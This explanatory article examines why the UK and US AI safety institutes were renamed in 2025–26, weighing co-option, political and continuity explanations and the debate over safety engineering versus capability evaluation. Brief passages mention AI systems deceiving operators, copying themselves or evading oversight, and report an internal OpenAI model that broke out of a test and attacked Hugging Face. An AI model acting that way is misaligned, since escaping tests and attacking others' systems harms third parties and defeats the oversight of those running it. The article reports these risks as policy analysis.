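# The 2025 renaming of the UK and US AI safety institutes

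## The two institutes, their new names and three explanations

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Each began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The British government renamed the UK institute on 14 February 2025, keeping the initials AISI. The Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, then gave it its current name in autumn 2026. Observers disagree about why both governments dropped the word "safety" within four months of each other. Some think defence and industry had taken over the cause of AI safety, some think the names followed a change in politics, and others think only the names changed and the work continued as before.

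### What the institutes do

Both bodies work mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Their central activity is capability evaluation, in which a developer gives government staff access to a model, often before release, to test what it can do. For example, staff may test whether the model would make a cyber-attack easier for someone with little skill. This is a narrower question than whether a hospital or a power company could safely rely on the model.

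The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the responsible British ministry, published the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, in 2023. The paper listed four areas for early tests. The first was dual-use capabilities, which a malicious person could turn to cybercrime, disinformation or weapons; such harm is usually called misuse. The second was societal impacts, such as biased outputs, manipulation and psychological harm. The third was how well the safeguards of AI systems would hold when the institute attacked them. The fourth was loss of control, meaning harm that arises because a system acts outside effective human oversight, perhaps by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

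Neither body licenses models. DSIT wrote that the UK institute was "not a regulator", would not be responsible for release decisions and would not designate any system as safe. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, US and Japanese institutes were all technical teams inside government, with a mandate for advanced AI and no regulatory powers. When a parliamentarian asked in July 2025 whether the UK institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark answered that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). In May 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described a place where someone could check a model and added "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

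Access to models therefore depends largely on the developers' consent. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* reported that eight leading developers agreed in November 2023 to give several governments early access. The developers only partly kept this promise. A committee of MPs found in a 2024 report that the UK institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, according to Mark Rowe's *MPs on AI*. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had declined to submit its latest model to the institute before release, according to Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*. In the US, Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted that a June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity did not compel companies to share information about their newest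 models. The US centre does, however, have a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment.

### How they began

The UK body had two names before it became an institute. The government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, made Ian Hogarth its chair in June and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September (Tevye Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, according to technology secretary Michelle Donelan's letter to the House of Lords (2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). It opened on 2 November, at the end of Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

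Only part of the taskforce became the institute. The taskforce had also been responsible for finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities, and Markson reported that both jobs stayed in the ministry. So the government gave testing and promotion to different teams, though DSIT also wrote that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption".

The US centre dates from the same week. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced it on 1 November 2023 in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, just after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and standards. Its first tasks were to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, find ways to authenticate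 AI-generated content and provide places for researchers to run tests. Congress had appropriated no money for it. In *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, which introduced Elizabeth Kelly as the first director, NIST attributed the institute's creation to Biden's direction and linked it to duties under his order. Because the institute was created at a president's direction, it was vulnerable when the presidency changed hands.

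### Timeline, 2025 to 2026

- 20 January 2025: Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order.
- 14 February 2025: The British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the name AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. The government published the details the same day in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.
- 29 May 2025: The US administration was considering the name "Center for AI Safety and Leadership", according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).
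- 3 June 2025: Lutnick announced the name CAISI and kept the centre within NIST. The date comes from ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.
- June 2026: Trump signed the order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the US centre, a report that the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites.
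- 22 July 2026: The new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and moved the UK institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* set out.
- September 2026: Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", an instruction that still confused some of them in December, as Lauren Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported. The US centre became CAISSI.
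- 12 October 2026: The administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information that Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised.
- 29 November 2026: The UK institute warned Burnham by letter that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He read the passage to a parliamentary committee the next day, and the MP Liam Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published the transcript.

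Only the British name gained the word "security". In the American name, "standards and innovation" replaced "safety", which had still been in a draft of the new name a few days earlier. The two institutes therefore did not both move from safety to security, at least in name, although Lutnick said a lot about national security when he announced the American change.

### Safety, security and defence

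Safety means preventing harm from any source, including design faults and accidents, while security means protecting against an adversary who intends harm. English separates the two more sharply than most languages do; Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, criticised the British change on the day of the announcement. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) compared studying only misuse to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is.

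Most of DSIT's original test areas fall clearly on one side of this line. Weapons, cybercrime and attacks on safeguards involve an adversary, while a biased answer usually does not. Loss of control is harder to classify. The Center for AI Policy treated it as a safety problem that the new British remit would neglect, since a malfunctioning system has no human perpetrator. But overseeing a system that can deceive its operators requires many of the same precautions as guarding against a hostile person, so a security institute could plausibly claim that work. The word "security" alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the UK institute's remit shrank.

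"Security" also blurs the difference between protecting people from AI and using AI for defence. A government team that measures whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen is doing the first, while an army that uses a model to sort intelligence or choose targets is doing the second. The same test can serve both purposes, since network defenders can treat a high score on hacking tasks as a warning and a military buyer can treat it as a reason to buy the model.

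This ambiguity led to one of the first disputes over the British name. The government said that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess the risks of frontier AI. AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, saw the partnership as a sign of a turn towards using frontier AI within the defense and national security apparatus. In that statement, the government described the work as risk assessment but did not say what the laboratory would do with the results.

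### Three explanations

AI Now's reading is an example of the co-option explanation, which its researchers Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West have argued at length. On this view, institutions of this kind secured public money and privileged access to models by promising to prevent harm, but their tests measured what models could do and set no standard that a system had to meet before anyone used it. Once governments wanted growth from AI and developers began selling to armed forces, these institutions could lend their authority to adoption. The explanation doesn't require anyone to have acted in bad faith. Proponents can point out that the British government announced the new name together with an agreement with Anthropic on AI in public services, and that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact"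 in government. However, the institutes were close to industry before they were renamed, and Araujo and colleagues noted in October 2024 that some analysts already feared for their impartiality. Proponents can reply that the co-option came before the renaming, but in that case the renaming is weak evidence of when it happened.

The realignment explanation attributes the new names to politics. Governments choose names for an audience, and the audience changed when Trump returned to office. The link is direct in the US, because the centre's name and origin tied it to a programme that the new president had revoked. It is harder to establish in Britain, where Labour had governed since July 2024. No election came between the old name and the new one, so any pressure had to come from abroad or from a change of mind within the government. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* connected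 the change with Britain's refusal, in the same week, to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris, and inferred that the UK would follow the US towards innovation with little regulation. That inference rests on the timing of the two events, and would be stronger with evidence that one government was responding to the other. The name CAISSI did come from a president's preference about vocabulary, but that preference didn't affect the word "safety", which had been dropped the year before.

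British officials offered the continuity explanation themselves. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security "from the start". They had every reason to say this after renaming the institute, but the founding paper gives them some support. In it, DSIT put both safety and security in scope and argued that only governments could run tests touching on national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. The continuity was incomplete, however, because DSIT had also planned to test for bias, which the government said in 2025 would not be a focus. In the US, Lutnick spoke of reform, and claims of continuity came mostly from other people. A source who had seen a draft of the American announcement told Axios that the responsibilities were largely the same, and the ARI post by Chris MacKenzie included a statement welcoming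 the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

If these explanations are to be more than attitudes, they have to imply different things about the record.

| Evidence | If co-option is right | If realignment is right | If continuity is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official texts | Adoption, growth and defence displace the promise to prevent harm | Words that the new politics dislikes disappear, and the vocabulary moves again when politics does | Old and new documents list much the same risks and tasks |
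| Timing | Changes track developers' moves into defence and government work | Changes track elections and summits, and governments close to Washington make similar ones | Nothing much breaks at the date of the renaming; any drift starts earlier |
| Work | Tests smooth the way for buyers and rarely stand in the way of a sale or a military use | Disfavoured topics such as bias end, and favoured ones such as Chinese models grow | The same teams go on publishing on the same questions, loss of control included |
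| Money and control | Defence bodies or developers gain a say over budgets, staff or publication | New political masters replace leaders and pull the body closer | Budgets, leaders and reporting lines stay put, or change for unrelated reasons |

Some findings, such as more testing for cyber-attacks, would hardly help to choose between the explanations. A military customer would want that testing, and it suits a government that talks about national security, but it was also in the British plan of 2023. Work on loss of control is more informative. If the UK institute had stopped it after February 2025, that would be strong evidence against the continuity explanation. If the work went on, a defender of co-option would have to show that the results constrained nobody.

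The three explanations can also all be true at once, partly because they address somewhat different questions. Realignment concerns why a government changed the name, continuity concerns what the staff work on, and co-option concerns whom the work ends up serving. A minister might rename a body to please Washington while its scientists carried on with the same experiments, and a defence ministry might later find those experiments useful for buying AI. The same explanation also need not fit both countries. The British government that renamed its institute had inherited it seven months earlier and kept Hogarth as chair, while the American administration had revoked the order behind its institute.

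## The co-option argument and what it implies for public institutes

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) give the fullest statement of the co-option explanation in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, published in April 2025, two months after the British renaming and two months before the American one. They argue that AI developers and AI safety organisations have borrowed safety engineering terms and loosened their meanings, which makes it easier for armed forces to adopt systems that the older standards would reject. The complaint is partly professional, as Khlaaf is a safety engineer who once worked at OpenAI. Most of the paper concerns developers and the US military. It mentions the UK institute in only one sentence, so readers must infer what the argument implies for a public institute.

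### Who decides how safe is safe enough

The argument starts with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial reactors, developed some of the first formal methods for analysing the risks of a powerful technology. Khlaaf and Myers West take the ideas of risk tolerance and risk thresholds from him. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a society or a person will put up with. A risk threshold is the level above which someone must act and below which people may accept the risk. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail and how many people would die, but they cannot determine by measurement how many deaths are acceptable in return for electricity. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, which he took to be a risk people accept in everyday life.

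Starr also noticed that people care how harm is spread. Suppose an accident causes 365 days of disability. If only the total matters, one person losing a year is as bad as 365 people losing a day each. Most people think the first is worse, because each additional day harms the same person more than the one before. According to Starr, autocratic governments and armed forces tend to count the total, while democracies also give weight to what happens to individuals.

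Choosing a threshold is therefore a political act. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should only provide the estimate, and he considered it a mark of autocracy when they also made the decision. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI is being adopted without a democratic decision about acceptable risk. Governments have not agreed what failure rate they would accept from an AI system that helps choose targets. Developers and safety organisations have instead made their own cost-benefit argument, that the danger of losing a race with China, or of an AI catastrophe, outweighs the ordinary failures of hastily adopted systems. Khlaaf and Myers West call the race "purported" and the catastrophe "speculative", and point out that developers gain from both ideas. They also reject average human performance as a threshold, because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people do.

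A public institute that measures risks and leaves the decision to others is doing what Starr wanted experts to do. The UK institute described its work in much the same terms before the renaming. *Our First Year*, a November 2024 review by Ilott and Leung, its director and chief technology officer, said that the institute's evaluations gave governments an empirical basis for deciding whether and how to intervene. But nobody with democratic authority had decided what level of measured risk would be too high, and without regulatory powers, the institute could not have enforced such a decision.

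### Safety revisionism

Khlaaf and Myers West use the term "safety revisionism" for the replacement of established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones. Their first example is the word "safety", which an international standard defines as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Engineers always judge that risk for a particular system in a particular setting. Aviation authorities, for example, certify an aircraft design against the requirements for that kind of aircraft. In AI, by contrast, people often call a model safe if it follows human intentions (alignment) or lacks dangerous abilities. Khlaaf and Myers West grant that engineers can usefully bring systematic safety thinking to capability evaluations. But they argue that these evaluations address what a model might try to do, or what a criminal might do with it, and leave out how a system will fail when people depend on it.

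A more technical example is the "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. The threshold comes first, and the safety case shows that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reverses the order by using a safety case to help set the threshold. Anthropic's version, the "affirmative case", has a developer argue that a model will not autonomously undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. That claim contains no number, and the developer has not defined "autonomously" or "catastrophe" precisely enough for anyone to check it.

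The meaning of "red-teaming" has also drifted. In cybersecurity it means a staged attack on an organisation to test whether its defenders notice and respond. In AI it usually means prompting a model until it produces something harmful and then adjusting its safeguards. The nearest equivalent in safety engineering is a stress test at the edge of a system's operating range, which someone must first define.

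Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the new meaning of safety terms could mislead a "duty holder", the defence term for a person responsible for managing a risk. A duty holder who sees the words "safety case" may assume that the developer has met the military standard, and approve a system that only appears to comply. They present this as a danger and don't document any such approval. They also suggest that the change was politically damaging, because by the time J.D. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, the word had already lost its connection with things like reliable power stations.

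### What it takes to show a failure rate

The paper includes a table of safety integrity levels, which engineers use to specify how dependable a protective function must be. Each level gives a range for the probability that the function fails on demand, meaning when it has to work. For example, if software that must block any recommended air strike on a hospital fails on 1% of demands, it cuts the danger of such strikes by a factor of 100.

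| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk | Trials without a failure needed to show that the level has been reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | about 30,000 |

The first three columns follow Khlaaf and Myers West, and the last comes from a probability calculation. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of demands, and one trial doesn't affect the next, its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough trials that a system failing at rate *p* would pass them all only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*p* when *p* is small. Showing that the hospital filter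 fails on fewer than 1% of demands therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails on fewer than 0.01% takes about 30,000. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 475 in total to support the 1% claim.

Testers of AI models can easily run this many trials, at least for the lower levels. Ilott and Leung wrote that the UK institute asks a model hundreds of questions in its automated benchmarks. But the calculation works only if the trials resemble the real demands on a particular system, in roughly the proportions in which they will occur. A capability evaluation includes no such demands. If a model solves 120 of 300 hacking tasks, the 180 it missed don't show how often the hospital filter would fail, because none of them required the filter to act. A perfect score would be no better as evidence, and the people running the test would consider it the worst result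 because the model would have solved every hacking task.

The institute's other methods don't produce a failure rate either. In red-teaming, experts search for failures, so the share of their attempts that succeed depends on their skill and patience. In the institute's "human uplift" studies, researchers measure how much AI helps people, such as novices, with a potentially harmful task. The result is a difference in human performance, which is useful to a government worried about terrorism, but an army can't use it to determine whether a product will work.

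Two cases in Khlaaf and Myers West show what a general test can miss. Israeli forces used foundation models, which are trained for many purposes, to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza, although such models are known to be less accurate in Arabic. They also used an algorithm that estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data but did not account for switched-off phones or children without phones. A high score on a general benchmark would not have revealed either problem, but testing the systems for those specific uses might have.

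But failure rates also have limits. An attacker who finds a way round the hospital filter will use it repeatedly, so the filter's record on ordinary demands is then a poor guide to how often it will fail. Nor can anyone run 300 trials of the release of a new pathogen. For dangers like these, it is reasonable to assess what a model makes possible. The objection to capability evaluations is therefore strongest when they replace tests of the finished system. *Position* (2026) goes further and argues that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims that governance now demands. It counts the two renamings among the signs of a retreat from verifying catastrophic risks before deployment, but adds that each had its own cause.

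### Has assurance for military AI become weaker?

Khlaaf and Myers West expect that, as a result, armed forces will accept less evidence that their AI systems work, and that soldiers and civilians will suffer the failures. They also expect damage outside the military, because civilian and military safety standards borrow from each other. Their main institutional example is Task Force Lima, which the US Department of Defense set up to create a framework for evaluating foundation models. They write that the task force adopted capability evaluations instead of traditional defence methods, and that its work ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", which published few details of how it would carry out tests.

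Assurance in the US military does seem to have weakened, though much of this happened by open decision. According to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, the Pentagon has sharply curtailed its efforts to test major weapons systems and assess the risk of civilian harm. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) quotes a Pentagon memorandum under which the department must accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Officials willing to put that in writing hardly need to redefine a safety case to conceal weaker assurance. Their wording still gives the paper some support, since "alignment" comes from AI research, not weapons testing.

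Better support comes from contracts that The Intercept obtained by suing. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to build prototypes for military use and provide "risk forecasting", meaning predictions of the dangers that their own future models might bring. Khlaaf told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. Three months before the contracts, the paper had described a similar situation, in which the sellers of a technology advise the buyer on its risks. However, these deals were directly between the companies and the Pentagon, so developers could gain a say in military judgements of risk without going through a safety institute.

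AI developers have also clashed with defence officials. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. An appeals court upheld the designation in September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

### What would show that an institute had been co-opted

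Khlaaf and Myers West mention the UK institute in only one sentence, where they say it took an approach similar to Task Force Lima's. They are comparing methods and don't accuse the institute of approving a military system. One of the two sources they cite for the comparison is a post on safety cases that the institute published in August 2024, which suggests that it took this approach before it was renamed.

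In its statement on the day of the renaming in February 2025, AI Now was more open-minded and treated co-option as something that might yet happen. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the institute might investigate the dangers of using frontier models for defence, such as the risk that an adversary could extract sensitive data from them. AI Now also warned against superficial scrutiny that would give such systems a "clean chit" before they were ready, and called for independent safety-critical evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

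The harm described by the co-option argument occurs when a measurement of ability replaces evidence that a system is safe enough for its use, or when the people selling the system decide what counts as enough. Clear examples of the first would be an institute clearing models for military use based on capability evaluations, or a defence ministry accepting the institute's results instead of testing the system itself. The ministry might do this even if the institute never intended it, in which case the evidence might be in the ministry's purchasing records. Developers setting the institute's thresholds would be equally strong evidence of co-option. Consultation alone would not be enough, since most public bodies consult the industries they deal with. A clearer sign would be an institute adopting a company's own limit and then reporting that the company was within it, or dropping a limit because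 a company objected.

Research on misuse would not show that an institute had been co-opted. If an institute finds that a model helps novices to make a nerve agent, the finding can help the police to prevent an attack, but it gives a weapons buyer no reason to think the model is reliable. Joint work with defence scientists would not show co-option either, because it may be about protection or about procurement. Even a loss of interest in bias is weak evidence of co-option. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, argues that the new name removed the concerns of civil society from the institute's scope and left the people affected by AI with fewer ways to contest it. That is a real harm, but a government could cause it to please voters or an ally, without helping any arms buyer.

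Britain certainly has military demand for AI. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, report that the government plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, and that Burnham made agreements on military AI with Ukraine and the United States within a month of each other. They want mandatory testing. But when the Ministry of Defence announced a platform for screening models in November 2025, in *Launching the AI Model Arena*, it gave the UK institute no role. The ministry's Defence AI Centre and the company Advai would run the platform, which is to assess up to 100 models at once against military use cases. It will cover performance, security, reliability and robustness, with fuller tests to follow before deployment. Testing against specific uses is closer than capability evaluation to what Khlaaf and Myers West ask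 for, although the ministry's stated aim is to buy AI faster.

This division of labour may not last. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, describes Britain's expertise in evaluating defence AI as fragmented and under-resourced. The Ministry of Defence has more than 400 AI projects, and if it is short of testers, it might be tempted to rely on the UK institute's results.

The evidence on thresholds is less reassuring. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the UK and its partners agreed that frontier models should not have certain abilities, such as helping with chemical and biological weapons or evading human oversight, without suitable mitigations. They did not say how much of each ability was too much. Ilott and Leung wrote six months later that the institute was working out specific thresholds with industry, academia and international partners. This gave developers a part in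 the decision, though it did not leave the decision to them, and it happened while the institute still had "safety" in its name.

The institute had also answered the "clean chit" charge before anyone made it. Ilott and Leung wrote that its tests "are not 'government safety certificates'". If the institute keeps to this, it is not clearing models for anyone. Despite this disclaimer, a developer can still tell customers that a government has tested its model. Because the institute withholds some sensitive findings, outsiders can't always check whether the results justify buyers' confidence in them.

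### Securitisation

Other writers interpret the same events as securitisation, a term from security studies for recasting an issue as an existential threat, which then justifies exceptional measures and leaves decisions to a smaller circle. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published in June 2026 by the British defence think tank RUSI, cites both renamings as signs of it. The article accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security officials. But it objects that a few of them now decide who may use the most capable models, by criteria that nobody outside can see, whereas the European Union's AI Office has published legal powers to examine those models.

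RUSI also warns of capture, but it fears that the state will bend companies to its purposes, whereas AI Now's Khlaaf and Myers West fear that companies will take over decisions that belong to the public. Without shared standards, each company negotiates with the government alone and can do little to resist it. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) describes a case of such state pressure, in which safety language again served defence but harmed the developer. Anthropic had helped spread the claim that frontier AI is exceptionally dangerous, and the Pentagon used that claim against the company.

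Anton Leicht's March 2025 essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, gives a more everyday account of motives. Developers can hope for government ties that shut out new rivals, and defence firms for contracts. Safety advocates may calculate that Republicans will more readily regulate a strategic technology than a commercial one. Each group therefore talks as if securitisation were inevitable, and others adjust to what they hear. Leicht mocks the reaction with the line "Quick, rename the safety institute!" This fits the realignment explanation at least as well as co-option, since an institute can change its name to suit the mood without changing its standards.

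*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows how AI developers linked their requests for lighter regulation to competition with China. It also records that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models quickly. A company that wanted no scrutiny would have been unlikely to ask for this, though a sceptic could read it as a request for friendly examiners.

Security language can also serve the opposite purpose. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a legal duty to report AI incidents and calls frontier AI development a "security-critical" sector, alongside civilian nuclear power and aviation. It models the duty on existing rules in such industries. Khlaaf and Myers West also cite nuclear power and aviation as examples of how to handle risk, so here an appeal to national security leads towards the older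 standards.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) is a rare attempt to measure how official texts use the word "safety". It calculated which terms appear near one another more often than chance would predict in texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China, dating from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" was most closely associated with health in the European texts, with stability in the Chinese ones, and with robustness and reliability in the American ones, where alignment was not among the top five terms. Khlaaf and Myers West count both robustness and reliability as part of traditional safety, so the result is some evidence that safety revisionism had not taken over official American language. It is weak evidence because the study pooled three years of documents and so cannot show whether usage was changing. The study also covers no British texts.

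### Are the security risks real?

*Locked Down*, a 2026 essay by Leicht, argues that the dangers the institutes now focus on are real and that taking them seriously is good. It points to an internal OpenAI model that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such incidents have weakened one part of the co-option argument. In April 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West could describe harm by autonomous models as unverifiable speculation, but that description is no longer tenable. Khlaaf drew a different lesson when The Intercept asked about the Pentagon contracts, saying that companies whose models break into other firms' networks during tests are poor candidates to design the guardrails. Both points can be right, because the developers of a real risk may still be the wrong people to judge it.

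Leicht fears that intelligence agencies will end up with all the information and all the power to decide. He therefore wants civilian bodies such as the US centre to stay involved, along with independent evaluators and Congress. On this view, a public institute that works on security can protect democratic oversight, provided that it can still publish and that people outside government can question its findings. Khlaaf and Myers West would go further. They want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on risk thresholds before testers judge each military system against them in its intended use.

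## What British official texts said before and after

On 24 February 2025, ten days after he renamed the UK institute, Peter Kyle told Parliament in a written statement that the new name better reflected the staff's remit and "the priorities they have always focussed on". Readers can check this claim of continuity because the government had described those priorities several times under the old name.

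In November 2023, the UK government described the institute in DSIT's founding policy paper and in the launch press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) explained how the institute tested models. Ian Hogarth, the chair, also published progress reports, starting when the body was still a taskforce. Kyle and his ministry then explained the new name in four texts, beginning with a press release and Kyle's speech in Munich on 14 February 2025. On 24 February he made a written statement and sent a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology.

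The table shows which subjects each text includes in the institute's work, which it omits and which it expressly excludes. "Crime" here means offences such as fraud and child sexual abuse, but not hacking, which has its own row. The progress reports are from September 2023, February 2024 and May 2024.

| Area | Policy paper, Nov 2023 | Press release, Nov 2023 | Evaluations paper, Feb 2024 | Progress reports, 2023–24 | Press release, Feb 2025 | Munich speech, Feb 2025 | Letter, Feb 2025 | Written statement, Feb 2025 |
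|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Includes | Omits | Includes | Includes | Includes | Includes | Includes | Includes |
| Cyber | Includes | Omits | Includes | Includes | Includes | Includes | Includes | Includes |
| Crime | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits | Includes | Includes | Includes | Includes |
| Loss of control | Includes | Includes | Includes | Includes | Omits | Includes | Includes | Includes |
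| Societal impacts | Includes | Includes | Includes | Includes | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits |
| Bias | Includes | Includes | Includes | Omits | Excludes | Excludes | Excludes | Excludes |
| Defence partners | Includes | Omits | Omits | Omits | Includes | Includes | Includes | Includes |

The government's 2023 and 2025 press releases differ so much that they seem to describe different bodies, but its longer documents are much more alike. The 2023 release mentioned bias twice, called loss of control the "most unlikely but extreme risk" and never referred to weapons or cyber-attacks. The 2025 release led with weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, ruled out work on bias and left out loss of control. DSIT's founding paper covered weapons, hacking and loss of control as well as bias, and so did AISI's evaluations paper three months later. Much of the apparent change therefore came from which parts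 of a broad remit the government chose to publicise.

### Security work under the old name

Hogarth's claim that the focus had been on security "from the start" has some support in the early records. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven advisers in its first progress report, three of them from national security: the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; a deputy national security adviser; and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. The taskforce's first examples of risk were cyber-attacks and biological threats. It began a partnership on cyber-attacks with Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and put Heidy Khlaaf, who is the leading proponent of the co-option explanation, in charge of the work. This was among the taskforce's earliest security research. By October, the taskforce had 11 partner organisations across biosecurity, cybersecurity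 and deceptive behaviour (Hogarth, 2023).

Some of this research had produced results by the Bletchley summit. Trail of Bits divided a cyber-attack into tasks and scored language models against experts on each. It concluded that the models might help a novice with a limited number of the tasks, although it had no comparison with novices working unaided. The taskforce's own researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), published six months before the renaming, offered £950,000 for a year's help with tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

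But security was one focus among several. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, described the institute's first major project as "the sociotechnical evaluation of frontier AI systems". DSIT had defined "sociotechnical" as covering both the technical and social aspects of an issue, with bias in training data as an example. The project also included tests for weapons and hacking, so social questions didn't come first, but Hogarth gave them their own research director, the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield.

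The government had also called the security work safety work. When it appointed Hogarth in June 2023, it announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that his taskforce would lead "vital AI safety research". DSIT's founding paper defined both safety and security, with AI safety meaning the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether "deliberate or accidental". Under this definition, a terrorist's use of a model to make a pathogen was a safety problem, and the institute could have kept studying it without a new name.

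The same paper defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt them, damage them or steal information about them. By DSIT's definition, an AI Security Institute would guard models against hackers and thieves. Kyle meant something broader in 2025, as he applied the word to dangers that AI poses to people and the country, but he didn't offer a new definition in any of the four texts. The government had given "security" much of the meaning of "safety", and readers had to work out how much from lists of examples.

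Ministers had explained an earlier name change in a similar way. According to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), they adopted the name "Frontier AI Taskforce" in September 2023 to acknowledge the body's role in evaluating systems that might threaten "public safety and global security". A UK Parliament transcript records a committee chair later complaining to Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, about "continual name changes". If ministers say each new name better describes existing work, that explanation is not strong evidence that the work has stayed the same.

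### Bias

Kyle's "always" is hardest to reconcile with what the government had said about bias. In its 2023 launch press release, the government promised that the institute would explore "all the risks", and it listed social harms such as bias and misinformation first. It also promised technical tools, and its only example was analysing training data for bias. These tools were meant to stop developers "marking their own homework".

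Three months later, AISI reported two studies of bias. The first examined representative bias, the way a model portrays groups of people. Researchers repeated a 2023 experiment by Bianchi and colleagues on more and newer image generators, using the same prompts and taking the first 12 pictures from each model. Picture quality had improved, but the stereotypes remained. For example, some models still responded to "a poor white person" with mostly non-white faces.

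The institute designed the second study itself. It was about allocative bias, meaning unequal treatment in the opportunities a model offers people. The researchers invented teenagers with different interests, hobbies and personalities, then varied their sex and their parents' occupations, which stood for social class. A language model played a friend and recommended a career. For a teenager who liked French and History and had affluent parents, the model suggested diplomat in 93% of its answers and historian in 4%. When the same teenager had less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%.

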